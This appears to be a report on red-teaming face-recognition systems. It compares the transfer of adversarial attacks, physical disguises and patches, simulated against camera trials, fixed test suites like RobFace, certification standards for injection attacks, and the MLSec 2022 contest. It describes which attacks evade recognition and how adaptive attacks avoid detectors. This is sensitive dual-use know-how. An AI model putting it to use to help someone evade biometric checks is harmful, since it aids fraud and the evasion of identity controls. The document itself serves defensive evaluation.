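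where ASRᵢᵢ is the white-box success rate on network i and ASRᵢⱼ is the success rate of the same pictures on network j. The overall ratio T is the average over all the networks. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time on its own network and 40% and 30% on two others, its ratio is 0.7.

The paper compares its own dodging attack, BoundStyle, with an older one, DiffPrivate, on seven networks. Both use an image generator to change attributes such as a person's age or pose. The last column below is the white-box rate multiplied by the ratio, a rough estimate of success on other networks.

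| Photographs | Attack | White-box success | Transfer ratio | Estimated success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | BoundStyle | 54% | 0.76 | 41% |
| LFW | DiffPrivate | 65% | 0.43 | 28% |
| VGG-Face | BoundStyle | 63% | 0.86 | 54% |
| VGG-Face | DiffPrivate | 84% | 0.68 | 57% |

DiffPrivate is the stronger white-box attack on both LFW and VGG-Face. On other networks, BoundStyle seems clearly better on LFW, and the two are about equal on VGG-Face. A white-box ranking is therefore a poor predictor of a black-box one. The ratio of black-box to white-box success isn't enough to rank attacks either, because BoundStyle has the higher ratio even on VGG-Face, where the two have about equal black-box success, and an attack that succeeded 2% of the time on every network would have a perfect ratio of 1.

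The gap between the ratios depends partly on when DiffPrivate stops. It normally stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate, which leaves little margin for fooling a different network. When the researchers turned off early stopping, its ratio on LFW rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.61, about halfway to BoundStyle's. They attribute the gap to inherent differences between the attacks but warn that the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

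BoundStyle may also transfer well simply because its edits make a face look like a different person's. These ratios come from the strongest settings, where people couldn't recognise most of the edited faces either. Most networks should fail to match such pictures, whichever network the attacker used.

A defence can also widen the gap between the two attacks' success rates. Against the network RepVGG on LFW with no defence, DiffPrivate succeeded 62% of the time and BoundStyle about 60%. Feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in an image's pixel values, cut DiffPrivate's rate to about 30%. Such filters gave no meaningful protection against BoundStyle, probably because it makes broad changes to the face while DiffPrivate also relies on fine noise.

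A ratio can exceed 1. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a dodging pattern optimised on ArcFace succeeded 63.4% of the time against ArcFace under indoor light and 92.0% against FaceNet, for a ratio of 1.45. The ratio was this high because FaceNet was easier to fool, at least at the threshold used.

### The choice of surrogate

Most of these tests fix the surrogate, but a real attacker can choose one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) studies this choice with 60 networks that decide whether a face picture is fake. The networks combine six architectures, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of training pictures. The task differs from face recognition, but few studies of recognition vary so many properties separately.

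The researchers computed two attacks on every network and tried the results on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and the other was CW-EOT, which uses expectation over transformation.

| Surrogate | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| Average over every other network | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Best of all other networks for each picture | 91.9% | 90.0% |
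| Best for each picture, excluding networks with the target's architecture or training data | 29.7% | 62.6% |

Which attack transfers better depends on the surrogate networks the attacker has. CW-EOT transfers more than twice as well as AutoAttack when the attacker lacks a network like the target, but AutoAttack is slightly ahead when the attacker has the best surrogate for every picture.

AutoAttack benefited more from sharing the target's architecture, and CW-EOT from sharing its training data. Sharing the architecture added 22 points to AutoAttack's success rate and 13 to CW-EOT's, while sharing the training data added 3 and 19 points, respectively. *FACESEC*'s finding that architecture matters more than training data may therefore hold only for some attacks.

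The low averages don't show that the targets are safe. When the attacker could use the better of the two attacks for each picture, the success rate in the table's last row rose to 64.5%. But with 30 to 40 permitted surrogates and two attacks, each picture has 60 to 80 versions, and an attacker can't know in advance which will work. Only an attacker who could submit them all could expect to approach 64.5%.

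### What a red team can reuse

A red team can reuse a ranking with most confidence when the attacks are of the same kind, use the same surrogate and have widely different success rates. It could reasonably leave out FIM, which came last on all seven networks. A ranking that mixes noise with make-up or generated faces can help the team decide which attacks to try first, but not which to leave out. The team needs a new ranking if the system has a new face detector, filter or attack detector, even if the recognition network is unchanged. It has to measure success rates again in every case.

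Choosing the wrong attack matters most when the gap in success rates is large, and large gaps are the easiest to detect. In the Dlib and OpenCV example, a team that chose LowKey because it was strongest with matching detectors would succeed 23% of the time, while TIP-IM would succeed 56% of the time. A trial with 50 independent pairs of photographs per attack would very probably reveal that gap. Detecting the gap of about 5 points between the two best attacks on FaceNet would take roughly 1,500 pairs per attack, but choosing the weaker one would make little difference to the team's success rate.

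## Do tests on image files predict what happens at a real camera?

Most of the rankings compared so far come from image files, which a tester alters and feeds straight into the software. At a door or a border gate, the attacker has to print, wear or project the attack and show it to a camera. If tests on files predicted how attacks perform at a camera, a red team could skip most of its trials with volunteers.

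Tests on files take little effort, are repeatable and can cover many cells. The organisers of the 2025 challenge made 264,000 attack images, whereas Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) needed two days to take 1,120 photographs of 20 people for *Adversarial Camouflage*. Physical trials are also hard to compare. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) complain in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* that each team recruits a few volunteers and uses its own printer and lighting.

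Tests on image files leave out everything between the computer and the camera, including the printing, light and distance that Polyakov's taxonomy counts as physical conditions. The choice of material, such as paper or silk, also affects how much of a printed pattern survives, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Testers who only edit files would also miss attacks that exploit the camera itself. Some of these attacks use a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see, which disturbs the picture because many sensors read it row by row.

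### How pose and light change a ranking

Yang and colleagues recommend a simulator as a compromise. Theirs builds a 3D model of a face from one photograph, puts the attack on the model and renders it from different angles and in different light. The table shows the success rates of two impersonation attacks that use a hat, tested against the same network used to compute the attacks.

| Attack | Head tilts up and down | Head turns sideways | Light moves | All three |
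|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvHat | 63.1% | 84.5% | 89.8% | 39.4% |
| Face3DAdv | 75.3% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 56.5% |

AdvHat works better than Face3DAdv, the paper's own attack, when only the lighting changes or the head only turns sideways. Face3DAdv works better when the head tilts or when all of these conditions change at once. They all change together as someone walks up to a door, so a team that varied one condition at a time would overestimate both attacks and might choose the wrong one.

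The simulator covers angles that a trial with volunteers would miss. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises most physical studies of faces and other objects for testing only a few viewpoints or distances. However, Yang and colleagues didn't try to simulate the colour errors that printers make, so a pattern that depends on exact colours could work in the simulator and fail when printed.

### Three families and seven ratings

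Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 and sorted the attacks into three families by the physical medium they use.

| Family | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Hats, glasses, masks, stickers, make-up | People may notice it |
| Infrared | Infrared lamps, lasers | Many cameras filter out infrared light |
| Illumination | Projected patterns, altered lighting | The light needs precise positioning |

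The survey rates the attacks as low, medium or high on seven criteria: threat level, transferability, universality (whether one design works for many faces), robustness to changing conditions, imperceptibility, complexity and cost. For example, it rates infrared attacks high on transferability, imperceptibility and cost, but low to medium on robustness.

These ratings appear to be the reviewers' judgement, because the reviewers report no test of the three families under common conditions. They also say that differences in lighting, distance, angle and background make the published methods hard to compare fairly. Some of the ratings are debatable. The reviewers rate illumination attacks low for transferability, although they describe projection as useful in black-box settings. They also rate these attacks high for cost, but the lamp and tripod in Cao and colleagues' coloured-light attack cost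 less than $38.

A single rating can also hide differences between cameras. Petrelli and colleagues found that glasses with infrared lights failed in daylight with one of their cameras. An owner can test an attack on their own camera in an afternoon, and the result will be more useful to them than a rating of "low to medium". The survey's ratings are better suited to choosing which attacks to try.

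### The same patterns on generated pictures and painted faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested directly whether a simulation predicts the result on real faces. They optimised the colours, width and angle of stripes and chevrons to stop networks recognising the wearer. An image generator drew the patterns realistically onto web photographs of 32 people. The team then painted three patterns onto 20 volunteers and photographed them in five poses at two distances. The table shows how often ten networks, on average, still recognised the person.

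| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The patterns ranked in the same order on real faces, but the gap between the two optimised ones shrank from 43 percentage points to less than 3. The chevrons defeated recognition about three times in four in the generated pictures, but one time in five on real faces.

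The simulation was less reliable for ranking the networks. With the chevrons, the network IResNet18 recognised 17% of the generated pictures and TransFace 50%, but on painted faces IResNet18 recognised 97% and TransFace 91%. Only 28 of the 45 pairs of networks kept their order, while guessing would get about half right. The researchers conclude that simulation generally preserves the order of both patterns and networks, but their results support this much better for the patterns.

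Paint and cameras may not explain the whole difference, because the people and photographs also changed. The team photographed each volunteer on a single day in consistent light, which makes recognition easy. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a pattern lowers the similarity score by 0.35. A person whose web photographs score 0.60 without the pattern drops to 0.25 and escapes recognition, but a volunteer who starts at 0.80 drops to 0.45 and is still recognized. A cleaner test would draw the pattern digitally on the volunteers' own unpainted photographs and compare the results with those from their painted faces.

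*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between scores on image files and results at a real camera. It compared five dodging methods, each of which displays a pattern on a phone held in front of part of the face. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method at a commercial face-recognition camera.

| Method | Similarity on Face++ | Similarity on MobileFaceNet | Success at the camera |
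|---|---|---|---|
| DiPA with smoothing | 0.755 | 0.15 | 56% |
| DiPA | 0.777 | 0.17 | 48% |
| AdvMask | 0.784 | 0.30 | 28% |
| FaceOff | 0.787 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Sibling-Attack | 0.804 | 0.20 | 24% |

The paper's own two methods did best at the camera and had the lowest scores on both networks. AdvMask ranked last on MobileFaceNet but third at the camera. Chance could easily explain that difference, because 28% and 24% are only 35 and 30 successes out of 125.

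The similarity scores poorly predicted how much better one method would do than another at a real camera. On Face++, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.049 in similarity score, yet the best succeeded more than twice as often as the worst at the camera. A red team can reasonably use tests on image files to drop attacks that score far below the others, but it needs camera tests to estimate success rates.

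### A patch that did better on a network it wasn't built for

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* describes a greyscale forehead patch optimised using only similarity scores from an ArcFace network. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera and moving their heads naturally by up to 15 degrees. The researchers filmed each person for 60 seconds in room light and again in daylight. They added ten reference photographs of each participant to one of two public collections, LFW and CelebA, and counted the video frames in which the software misidentified the wearer.

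| Test | ArcFace (used to build the patch) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Image files, LFW | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Camera indoors, LFW | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| Camera outdoors, LFW | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| Camera indoors, CelebA | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| Camera outdoors, CelebA | 71.6% | 99.4% |

An attack usually does worse on an unseen network. One likely reason the FaceNet results break this pattern is that this FaceNet model is more sensitive than ArcFace to changes to the forehead. In the tests on LFW files, a plain grey rectangle fooled FaceNet 15.9% of the time and ArcFace 2.3%. A piece of forehead from another person's photograph fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time and ArcFace 5.7%. The optimised patch beat the pasted forehead by 75 percentage points on ArcFace but only 18 on FaceNet, so much of the apparent transfer could come from FaceNet's sensitivity.

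A strict threshold for FaceNet may also have contributed in the file test, but the paper doesn't report the thresholds or their false match rates.

The threshold may not matter in the camera test, because the researchers appear to count a frame as a success when a stranger's photograph scores higher than the wearer's own. Suppose the patch lowers the wearer's similarity to their own photographs to 0.40 on both networks. If the closest stranger scores 0.35 on ArcFace and 0.50 on FaceNet, only FaceNet misidentifies the wearer. A larger collection is more likely to include a stranger who scores higher than the wearer, which may be why the patch did better with CelebA's 10,177 people than with LFW's 5,749.

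The paper doesn't report how often the software misidentified the same people on camera without a patch. FaceNet may have made many mistakes even without one, especially when people were far from the camera. Because the file test and the camera test define success differently, the fall from 80.7% to 63.4% on ArcFace doesn't measure how much the camera weakened the attack.

The indoor and outdoor results are also too close to separate with ten people. At 30 frames a second, each condition would give 18,000 frames, but frames of the same person are very similar. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the formula for effective attempts reduces 18,000 frames to about 100, enough to estimate a rate to within about 9 points either way. (The paper's section on limitations describes the whole physical test as indoors, which contradicts its outdoor results.)

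### Disguises that need no computation

Petrelli and colleagues collected 120 ideas from six product designers, who imagined what they would wear to avoid recognition without discussing what the software could do. In the laboratory, 19 of the ideas defeated every combination of camera and software that the researchers tried.

The seven disguises that followed were three patterned snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled over the face), safety goggles, glasses with small lights, and two hats that light up the face. The first 14 participants wore them past cameras in a hall, in a corridor and at a simulated control gate. At the gate, both networks recognised everyone without a disguise and more than 70% of people in seven of the ten disguise conditions (the lit items were also tested switched off). In the hall, the better network recognised at least 70% of people only with no disguise and with one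 of the hats switched off. The high camera and uneven lighting there helped the dodgers a good deal.

The larger trial, with 39 people, used only the gate, where the software worked best. The researchers ran the 429 video clips through 54 combinations of network, face detector and distance measure, using six networks, although the paper's abstract mentions three. Later they ran the same clips through newer networks and enlarged the database from the 39 participants to about 3,000 people. The table shows how often the software correctly identified the 22 white participants.

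| Disguise | Best older combination for each disguise | Newer network, 39 people | Newer network, about 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Hat with white light | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Glasses with lights | 59% | 55% | 57% |
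| Hat with coloured lights | 68% | 57% | 65% |

The snood with lines was the best disguise against the older software. The newer network recognised most people wearing it when the database was small. With a larger database, the snood was again the best disguise. All three columns use the same footage, so the differences come from the software and the database. Even a ranking from a physical trial therefore applies only to the software and database used in that trial.

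The hat with white light had less effect on black participants. Petrelli and colleagues say it made these participants' faces easier to recognise, but the best older combinations identified seven of the eight (88%) without a disguise and six (75%) with the light on.

Trying a disguise on a few researchers also predicted later results poorly. Glasses with ultraviolet lights worked very well in the laboratory, but the team replaced the lights with weaker visible-light ones to make the glasses practical to wear. Participants wore this version, and it was much less effective than the team had expected.

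### Are optimised patterns better than simple disguises?

Most of the make-up that Petrelli and colleagues tried failed, as did a face mask and a projection of another person's face. Other researchers had succeeded with computed versions of all three, so Petrelli and colleagues infer that those attacks worked because of the computed pattern, not the object carrying it. The painted faces support this, because random patterns had much less effect than optimised ones. Adversa AI's glasses also succeeded in front of cameras, but without success rates, that result doesn't settle whether the pattern or the object was responsible.

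The snoods defeated the older software most of the time without any computation. But they cover much more of the face than a forehead patch does, and a guard would probably stop someone with printed fabric over their face.

The two approaches can't be ranked from the published rates, because the studies used different people, networks, databases and definitions of success. A fair trial would put an optimised pattern and a designer's pattern on the same snood. The designer's pattern should be a good one, since the choice of print alone changed the older software's recognition rate from 48% to 18%.

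### What a second team needs to know

Changing only the definition of success can reverse a result. Suppose the software finds a face in 20 frames of a dodging attempt. It names the wearer correctly in eight frames and names strangers in the other 12, with no stranger named more than five times. The attempt succeeds if success means that the software misidentifies the wearer in most frames, but fails if it means that the name given most often is wrong.

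- Counted frame by frame, as in the forehead-patch study, the attack succeeds 60% of the time.
- Counted by the most frequent name, as in the disguise study, it fails, because the wearer gets the most votes.
- *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, counts a person as successfully attacked if at least one of 20 images fools the software. Under this rule the attack succeeds.

With the *CAAP* rule, an attack that works on only 5% of independent images would have a success rate of 64%. A red team should use the rule that the real system applies. If a door opens as soon as one frame matches, an impersonator needs only one matching frame, while a dodger has to prevent a match in every frame.

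In Polyakov's taxonomy, the trials at the gate and in the corridor would both count as "dynamic physical", although their results were very different. Making every condition a new dimension would create too many cells, since three distances, three kinds of light and five poses would split each cell into 45. Keeping the label and recording the conditions with each result is more practical.

| Record | Why it matters |
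|---|---|
| Material, printer or light source, and size | Printing changes colours, and weaker lights spoiled the glasses |
| Exact position on the face | The forehead patch lost nearly all its effect when the researchers removed one edge |
| Camera, lens, resolution and compression | Infrared glasses failed in daylight with one camera |
| Camera height and distance | Recognition was much worse in the hall than at the gate |
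| Brightness and direction of the light at the face | Lighting changed which hat attack was better |
| Range of head movement, and which movements happened together | Combined movements weakened both hat attacks |
| Number of people, skin tone and everyday glasses | The lit hat affected white and black participants differently |
| Software version, face detector, threshold and database size | A larger database changed which disguise was best |
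| Definition of a success | The same 20 frames can count as a success or a failure |
| Results with no attack, and with an unoptimised version | FaceNet often failed with an ordinary piece of forehead |

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) specifies photo paper for printing the patches, because it keeps the colours closer to the digital version, and tests faces turned sideways by 25 and 45 degrees and tilted by 15. It also notes that the software may mistake an impersonator for a third person, neither the attacker nor the target. A record should therefore show separately how often the system failed to recognise the attacker and how often it accepted them as the target.

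Written records are especially important because other teams rarely get the original footage. Petrelli and colleagues withheld their pictures of participants for privacy and ethical reasons, as did Borsukiewicz and colleagues. With its volunteers' consent, a red team can keep its own recordings and run them again whenever the vendor updates the software. It would need to film again if the owner moved the camera or changed the lighting.

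## Can a fixed list of attacks replace a red team?

A red team that keeps its recordings can show the same attacks to the next product it tests. A fixed list like this appeals to buyers because differences in the results come from the products and not from how inventive the testers were. A second laboratory can also repeat the test and should get the same result. Buyers can make passing the test a condition of a contract, which is hard to do when the test has no fixed content.

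### A test made of stored pictures

RobFace, a test suite from 2025, is a fixed list in the strictest sense. An ordinary robustness test computes a new attack for every photograph and every network, which can take hours. RobFace instead contains pictures that its developers altered in advance and chose because they transfer well between networks. A tester runs a system on these pictures once and calculates

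estimated robustness = correct answers / number of face pairs.

The test needs only the system's decision on whether two faces match, so it also works on a black-box product. It covers eight kinds of alteration, including faint noise, glasses, face masks and changes in lighting, pose and age.

The developers built the suite from 6,000 pairs of photographs, altering one face in each pair step by step with a single surrogate model. They kept weak versions as well as strong ones, because a picture that fools every network, or none, can't be used to tell networks apart. For glasses, this produced about 600,000 candidates. They then searched for a small selection on which the scores of five known networks closely followed their scores under PGD, the standard attack that *FACESEC* also used. They ended up with 2,334 pictures of faces with glasses.

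RobFace's developers validated the suite on nine networks by measuring the correlation between its estimates and the PGD results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The overall correlation ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks and several other alterations. It averaged 0.95 on the networks that were not used in the selection. RobFace took 14 to 167 seconds on average for each network and kind of alteration, while PGD took between 19 minutes and almost four hours.

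The evidence on unseen networks is weaker than the correlation of 0.95 suggests. The developers say they held back three networks, although taking five of the nine would leave four. With three networks, two unrelated sets of scores would reach a correlation of 0.95 by chance about one time in ten. The agreement across eight kinds of alteration makes chance less likely, but all the results come from the same small pool of networks.

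A high correlation also doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. Suppose PGD leaves three networks with 20%, 40% and 60% of their answers correct, while the stored pictures leave them with 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but an owner who saw only the second set of figures would think all three networks much safer than they are. The developers found such a gap for changes of light, where RobFace ranked the networks correctly but gave different accuracy levels. RobFace is therefore better at comparing networks than at estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

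A list of attacks can fail on networks that weren't used to select it. In a side experiment, the developers removed a safeguard that stopped the selection from fitting the five known networks too closely. The correlation for glasses rose to 1.0 on those five but was −0.83 on the unseen networks, so the list ranked the unseen networks in nearly reverse order.

### What certification laboratories do

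Laboratories that certify products work from a looser list. A standard sets what the evaluators must cover and how long they must try, but the evaluators make the attacks themselves. The number of attempts varies. In one Level 3 PAD test, the Canberra laboratory BixeLab used 100 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*.

For injection attacks, European laboratories follow the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, which is also the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. The table shows the three test levels in the proposal for that standard, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024). An instrument here is a false image or video, and a method is a way of getting it into the data stream.

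| Level | Instruments | Methods | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None, only a statement of conformity | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 kinds | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 kinds | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the upper two levels, the evaluators must include some instruments and methods that aren't in the security target, the document that sets out the threats the product is meant to resist. A vendor therefore can't prepare for the whole test using only its own security target.

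The proposal doesn't require many attempts with each instrument. One successful attack is enough to identify a weakness, and repeating the attack shows that attackers could exploit it. Making only a few attempts makes more sense for injection than for masks or photos, because an app that blocks a fake camera will usually block it every time, whereas a liveness check may accept a mask at one angle and reject it at another.

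Kévin Carta edits both the European and the international document. In *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) argues that without a common method, each laboratory could write its own test plan, and buyers couldn't compare the results. He also directs a laboratory that sells these tests, so he has an interest in demand for them, but he warns his audience that no system is invulnerable.

The main documents and programmes are at different stages.

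| Document or programme | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection attacks | Provisional, in use since November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Injection attacks | In preparation, publication due in 2027 |
| FIDO Alliance certification | Sign-in components and remote face verification | Requirements from 2025 cover deepfake video as a presentation attack |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 (*Digital Identity Guidelines*) | Digital identity checks | Published in 2025 |

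CEN approved CEN/TS 18099 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two whether to make it a full European standard, so that review is now due. According to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, the NIST guidelines refer to CEN/TS 18099. A reference alone doesn't oblige anyone to buy a product that has passed the test.

Buyers also have to be careful with level numbers, because each scheme has its own scale. BixeLab uses Levels 1 to 3 for PAD and Level 5 for injection, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. In the European specification, Level 3 is the top level, called High. A Level 5 pass from one laboratory therefore isn't necessarily harder to get than a Level 3 pass from another.

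### The European deadline at the end of 2026

These tests will soon be compulsory for some European companies. *TS 119 461* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets requirements for checking people's identities on behalf of trust service providers, companies that issue things like electronic signature certificates. If the check is remote and relies on an identity document, an accredited laboratory must have tested the defences before the end of 2026.

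The injection test must be at the Substantial level for "Baseline" identity checks and at the High level for the more demanding "Extended" ones. PAD needs a separate evaluation under ISO/IEC 19989-3, the adaptation of Common Criteria. The laboratory must repeat both at least every two years. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, adds that the deadline for qualified trust service providers, a special status under EU law, also covers the matcher's performance.

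A buyer has to check both that a vendor has a certificate and what level it is for. For example, the French company Unissey passed at the Substantial level, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. That level would be enough for Baseline checks but not for Extended ones.

ETSI sets no maximum APCER because the technology improves too quickly for a fixed figure. Each provider must state its own goal, at least as good as industry best practice, and meet it. Two providers could therefore both comply while letting through quite different shares of attacks. Providers must also limit the number of retries, but they choose their own limit.

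Providers have to keep their defences up to date between evaluations, so after a year the software in use may differ a good deal from the version the laboratory tested. A provider could run a fixed list of attacks after every update to check that no old weakness has come back, and leave the search for new ones to the next full test.

The supply of tests is growing along with the demand. The American laboratory iBeta started offering injection tests up to the High level in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, also reports that there are more qualified laboratories.

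### What "blocked all attacks" means

*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports a typical success from October 2026. BixeLab tested Idemia Public Security's injection defences, which blocked every attack. The result is useful evidence because the testers were specialists, but it applies only to the attacks they tried, on the version they tested, in the time they had.

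The number of attempts behind such a result can vary greatly, even at one laboratory. BixeLab reports 48 injection attempts in its letter about a FaceTec product. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports 600 attempts on an Aware product, with ten kinds of instrument and four methods. Every attempt failed in both tests. If the attempts were independent, the rule for zero successes means the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% in the first test and 0.5% in the second.

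Even 600 attempts may include only a few of each attack. If BixeLab divided them equally among the 40 combinations of instrument and method, each combination got 15 attempts, and a combination could still have a true success rate of 18%. The small number of attempts matters less if the app blocks a method completely, because further attempts with that method would also fail. For injection, a buyer should therefore first ask how many different methods the laboratory tried.

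A perfect score can also leave part of a product untested. iProov (2026) describes a 40-day test of its own software by the laboratory Ingenium, which was to use at least three injection methods and 15 instruments. None of the injection methods worked, so the evaluators never delivered a deepfake. The ISO/IEC proposal allows evaluators to stop at this point. The result reflects well on the app's outer defences, but it doesn't show whether the software would recognise a deepfake if an attacker found another way in.

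A buyer can't use perfect scores to choose between the vendors that have them. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports another perfect score, for web, Android and iPhone software. Under the ISO/IEC proposal, the developer decides whether to publish the laboratory's report, so buyers will hear about far more passes than failures. A perfect injection score also doesn't cover masks or forged documents.

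### Training for the test

Once a list is public, developers can prepare for it. RobFace's creators showed this by retraining a network on their own suite, which raised its score for glasses from 0 to 0.98. When they selected new glasses pictures, the score fell to 0.52.

The retraining had made the network more robust, but nearly half of the gain disappeared on a new selection of pictures. These came from the same pool of candidates as the originals, so the network might have done even worse against an unfamiliar attack. Even an honest vendor's score will improve faster than its product's security if its engineers fix only the weaknesses that the public test reveals.

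Attackers can also prepare for the defence. An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. Suppose a vendor adds a detector D that gives altered pictures a high score. Attacks from before the detector existed do nothing to avoid it, so it may catch nearly all of them. An adaptive impersonator looks for a change δ that makes

cos(f(x + δ), f(r)) − λ D(x + δ)

as large as possible. The first part is the similarity to the victim, as in the first section, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the detector. The result may match the victim slightly less well than the old attack did, but that hardly matters if the old attack now gets caught.

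After Cao and colleagues retrained their PAD model, they optimised the colour of their light again, and it still fooled the model most of the time. A tester with a fixed set of the old colours couldn't have measured this.

Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) describes a similar case in the phishing half of the 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. A year earlier, entrants could get phishing pages past the detectors by encoding the pages' HTML. The organisers responded by training some of the new detectors on the decoded page, which stopped the older attacks. The new detectors would have looked secure if tested only against a list of the previous year's attacks, but entrants found other ways past them.

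### A contest without a list

The other half of the competition was about face recognition. Entrants altered photographs of celebrities so that a black-box network misidentified each person as another, while the pictures still looked like the originals. They could use any method. The organisers had already hardened the network against adversarial examples, which defeated one entrant's first attempt at face swapping.

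Each entry received two scores. The confidence score measured how strongly the network identified the picture as the victim, and had a maximum of 90. The stealth score measured how similar the picture was to the original. The table shows five of the top six entries.

| Place | Entrant | Main method | Confidence | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | Pasted face, then optimised changes | 89.9999 | 54.3 |
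| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | Optimised noise from several surrogates | 89.9995 | 48.7 |
| 3 | Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | Pasted face | 89.9983 | 57.7 |
| 4 | Jérôme Rony | Optimised changes from a surrogate | 89.9845 | 61.1 |
| 6 | Ryan Reeves | Face swap, blended with the original | 89.0298 | 52.8 |

Bunzel and Graner took third place and a "Science Award" by pasting the victim's face into the other person's photograph and adjusting its position, size, angle and transparency. They did not optimise individual pixels. Their best results took about 200 requests per attack, but an attack that merely succeeded took as few as 7.7 on average. A test suite made only of computed noise would have missed this attack. The winner also started from a pasted face.

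Rony reached 89.98 with only a few hundred requests, in a contest where entrants made millions of requests in total. He developed the attack on a surrogate model and made it work for many crops of the picture, because he couldn't know which crop the network would use.

These entries are ranked by confidence score, although the first four differ by less than 0.02 points out of 90. Meinke spent several hours on an improvement of 0.0005%. The separate stealth scores show a more important difference. Rony was fourth on confidence but had the highest stealth score of all. If the organisers had added the two scores, he would have come first of these five, and the runners-up, Zhao's team, would have come last.

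Publishing both scores lets each owner decide which matters more. At an unattended door, all five attacks would be about equally worrying, and the number of requests would matter more than tiny differences in score. If a person reviews the pictures, the stealth score matters more, though it is only a rough guide.

Reeves found that changing a picture's dimensions could raise the system's confidence from about 0.5 to 0.99 or more. Few people would have put this on a list of attacks. The weakness probably lay in how the system resized or cropped pictures before recognition, a step that a tester can easily overlook when studying the network itself.

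The contest has its own limits as evidence. Adversa AI concludes that adversarial attacks did better overall than deepfakes and presentation attacks, but entrants submitted image files, so nobody had to get a picture past a camera or a liveness check. The results of an open contest also depend on who enters. If no one had thought of pasting faces, the organisers might have concluded that the network resisted simple attacks.

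### A fixed core, a free search and a rule for new attacks

A fixed list of attacks can replace the part of a red team's work that compares products, but not the part that looks for new attacks. Both kinds of work fit well into one engagement. In a 16-day test, for example, a team might spend three days running the fixed list, ten searching for new attacks, and three repeating the attacks it discovered and writing the report.

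The core should contain attacks from the cells that matter to most owners, with the same pairs of faces, thresholds and number of tries for every product. The team should keep part of the core secret, or make a fresh selection for each round as RobFace's developers did, so that vendors can't train on the exact pictures. The team can publish the old selection after each round so that others can check the results.

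In the free search, testers choose attacks to suit the product and adapt them to its defences. The team should report these results separately, because the number of discoveries depends partly on luck and skill. Suppose the team finds three weaknesses in product A and one in product B. Product A may be worse, or the testers may have had a good idea while testing it. The testers can find out by trying all four attacks on both products.

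A newly discovered attack should enter the taxonomy as soon as a second tester has repeated it. How much the taxonomy has to change depends on the attack.

| What the team found | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that fits an existing cell | Add it to that cell | A new pattern for printed glasses |
| An attack that needs an option the taxonomy lacks | Add the option | A pasted face, which isn't among Polyakov's forms |
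| Attacks in one cell that need different repairs | Add a dimension | A replaced video and a replaced template are both "digital", so the taxonomy needs the point of entry |
| Attacks in one cell whose results depend on the test conditions | Record the condition with each result | The face detector that the attacker used |

The team should add a dimension only when it would change what an owner does, because each new dimension multiplies the number of cells. The team also has to classify the old results along the new dimension. If the records don't show where an earlier attack entered the system, the team should enter "unknown" rather than guess.

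New attacks should enter the core less often than they enter the taxonomy, perhaps once a year, because scores from before and after a change can't be compared directly. Suppose a product blocked 92% of attacks in last year's core and blocks 85% in this year's. The product may have got worse, or the new core may be harder. The team can tell which by running both versions of the core on the same few products at each changeover.
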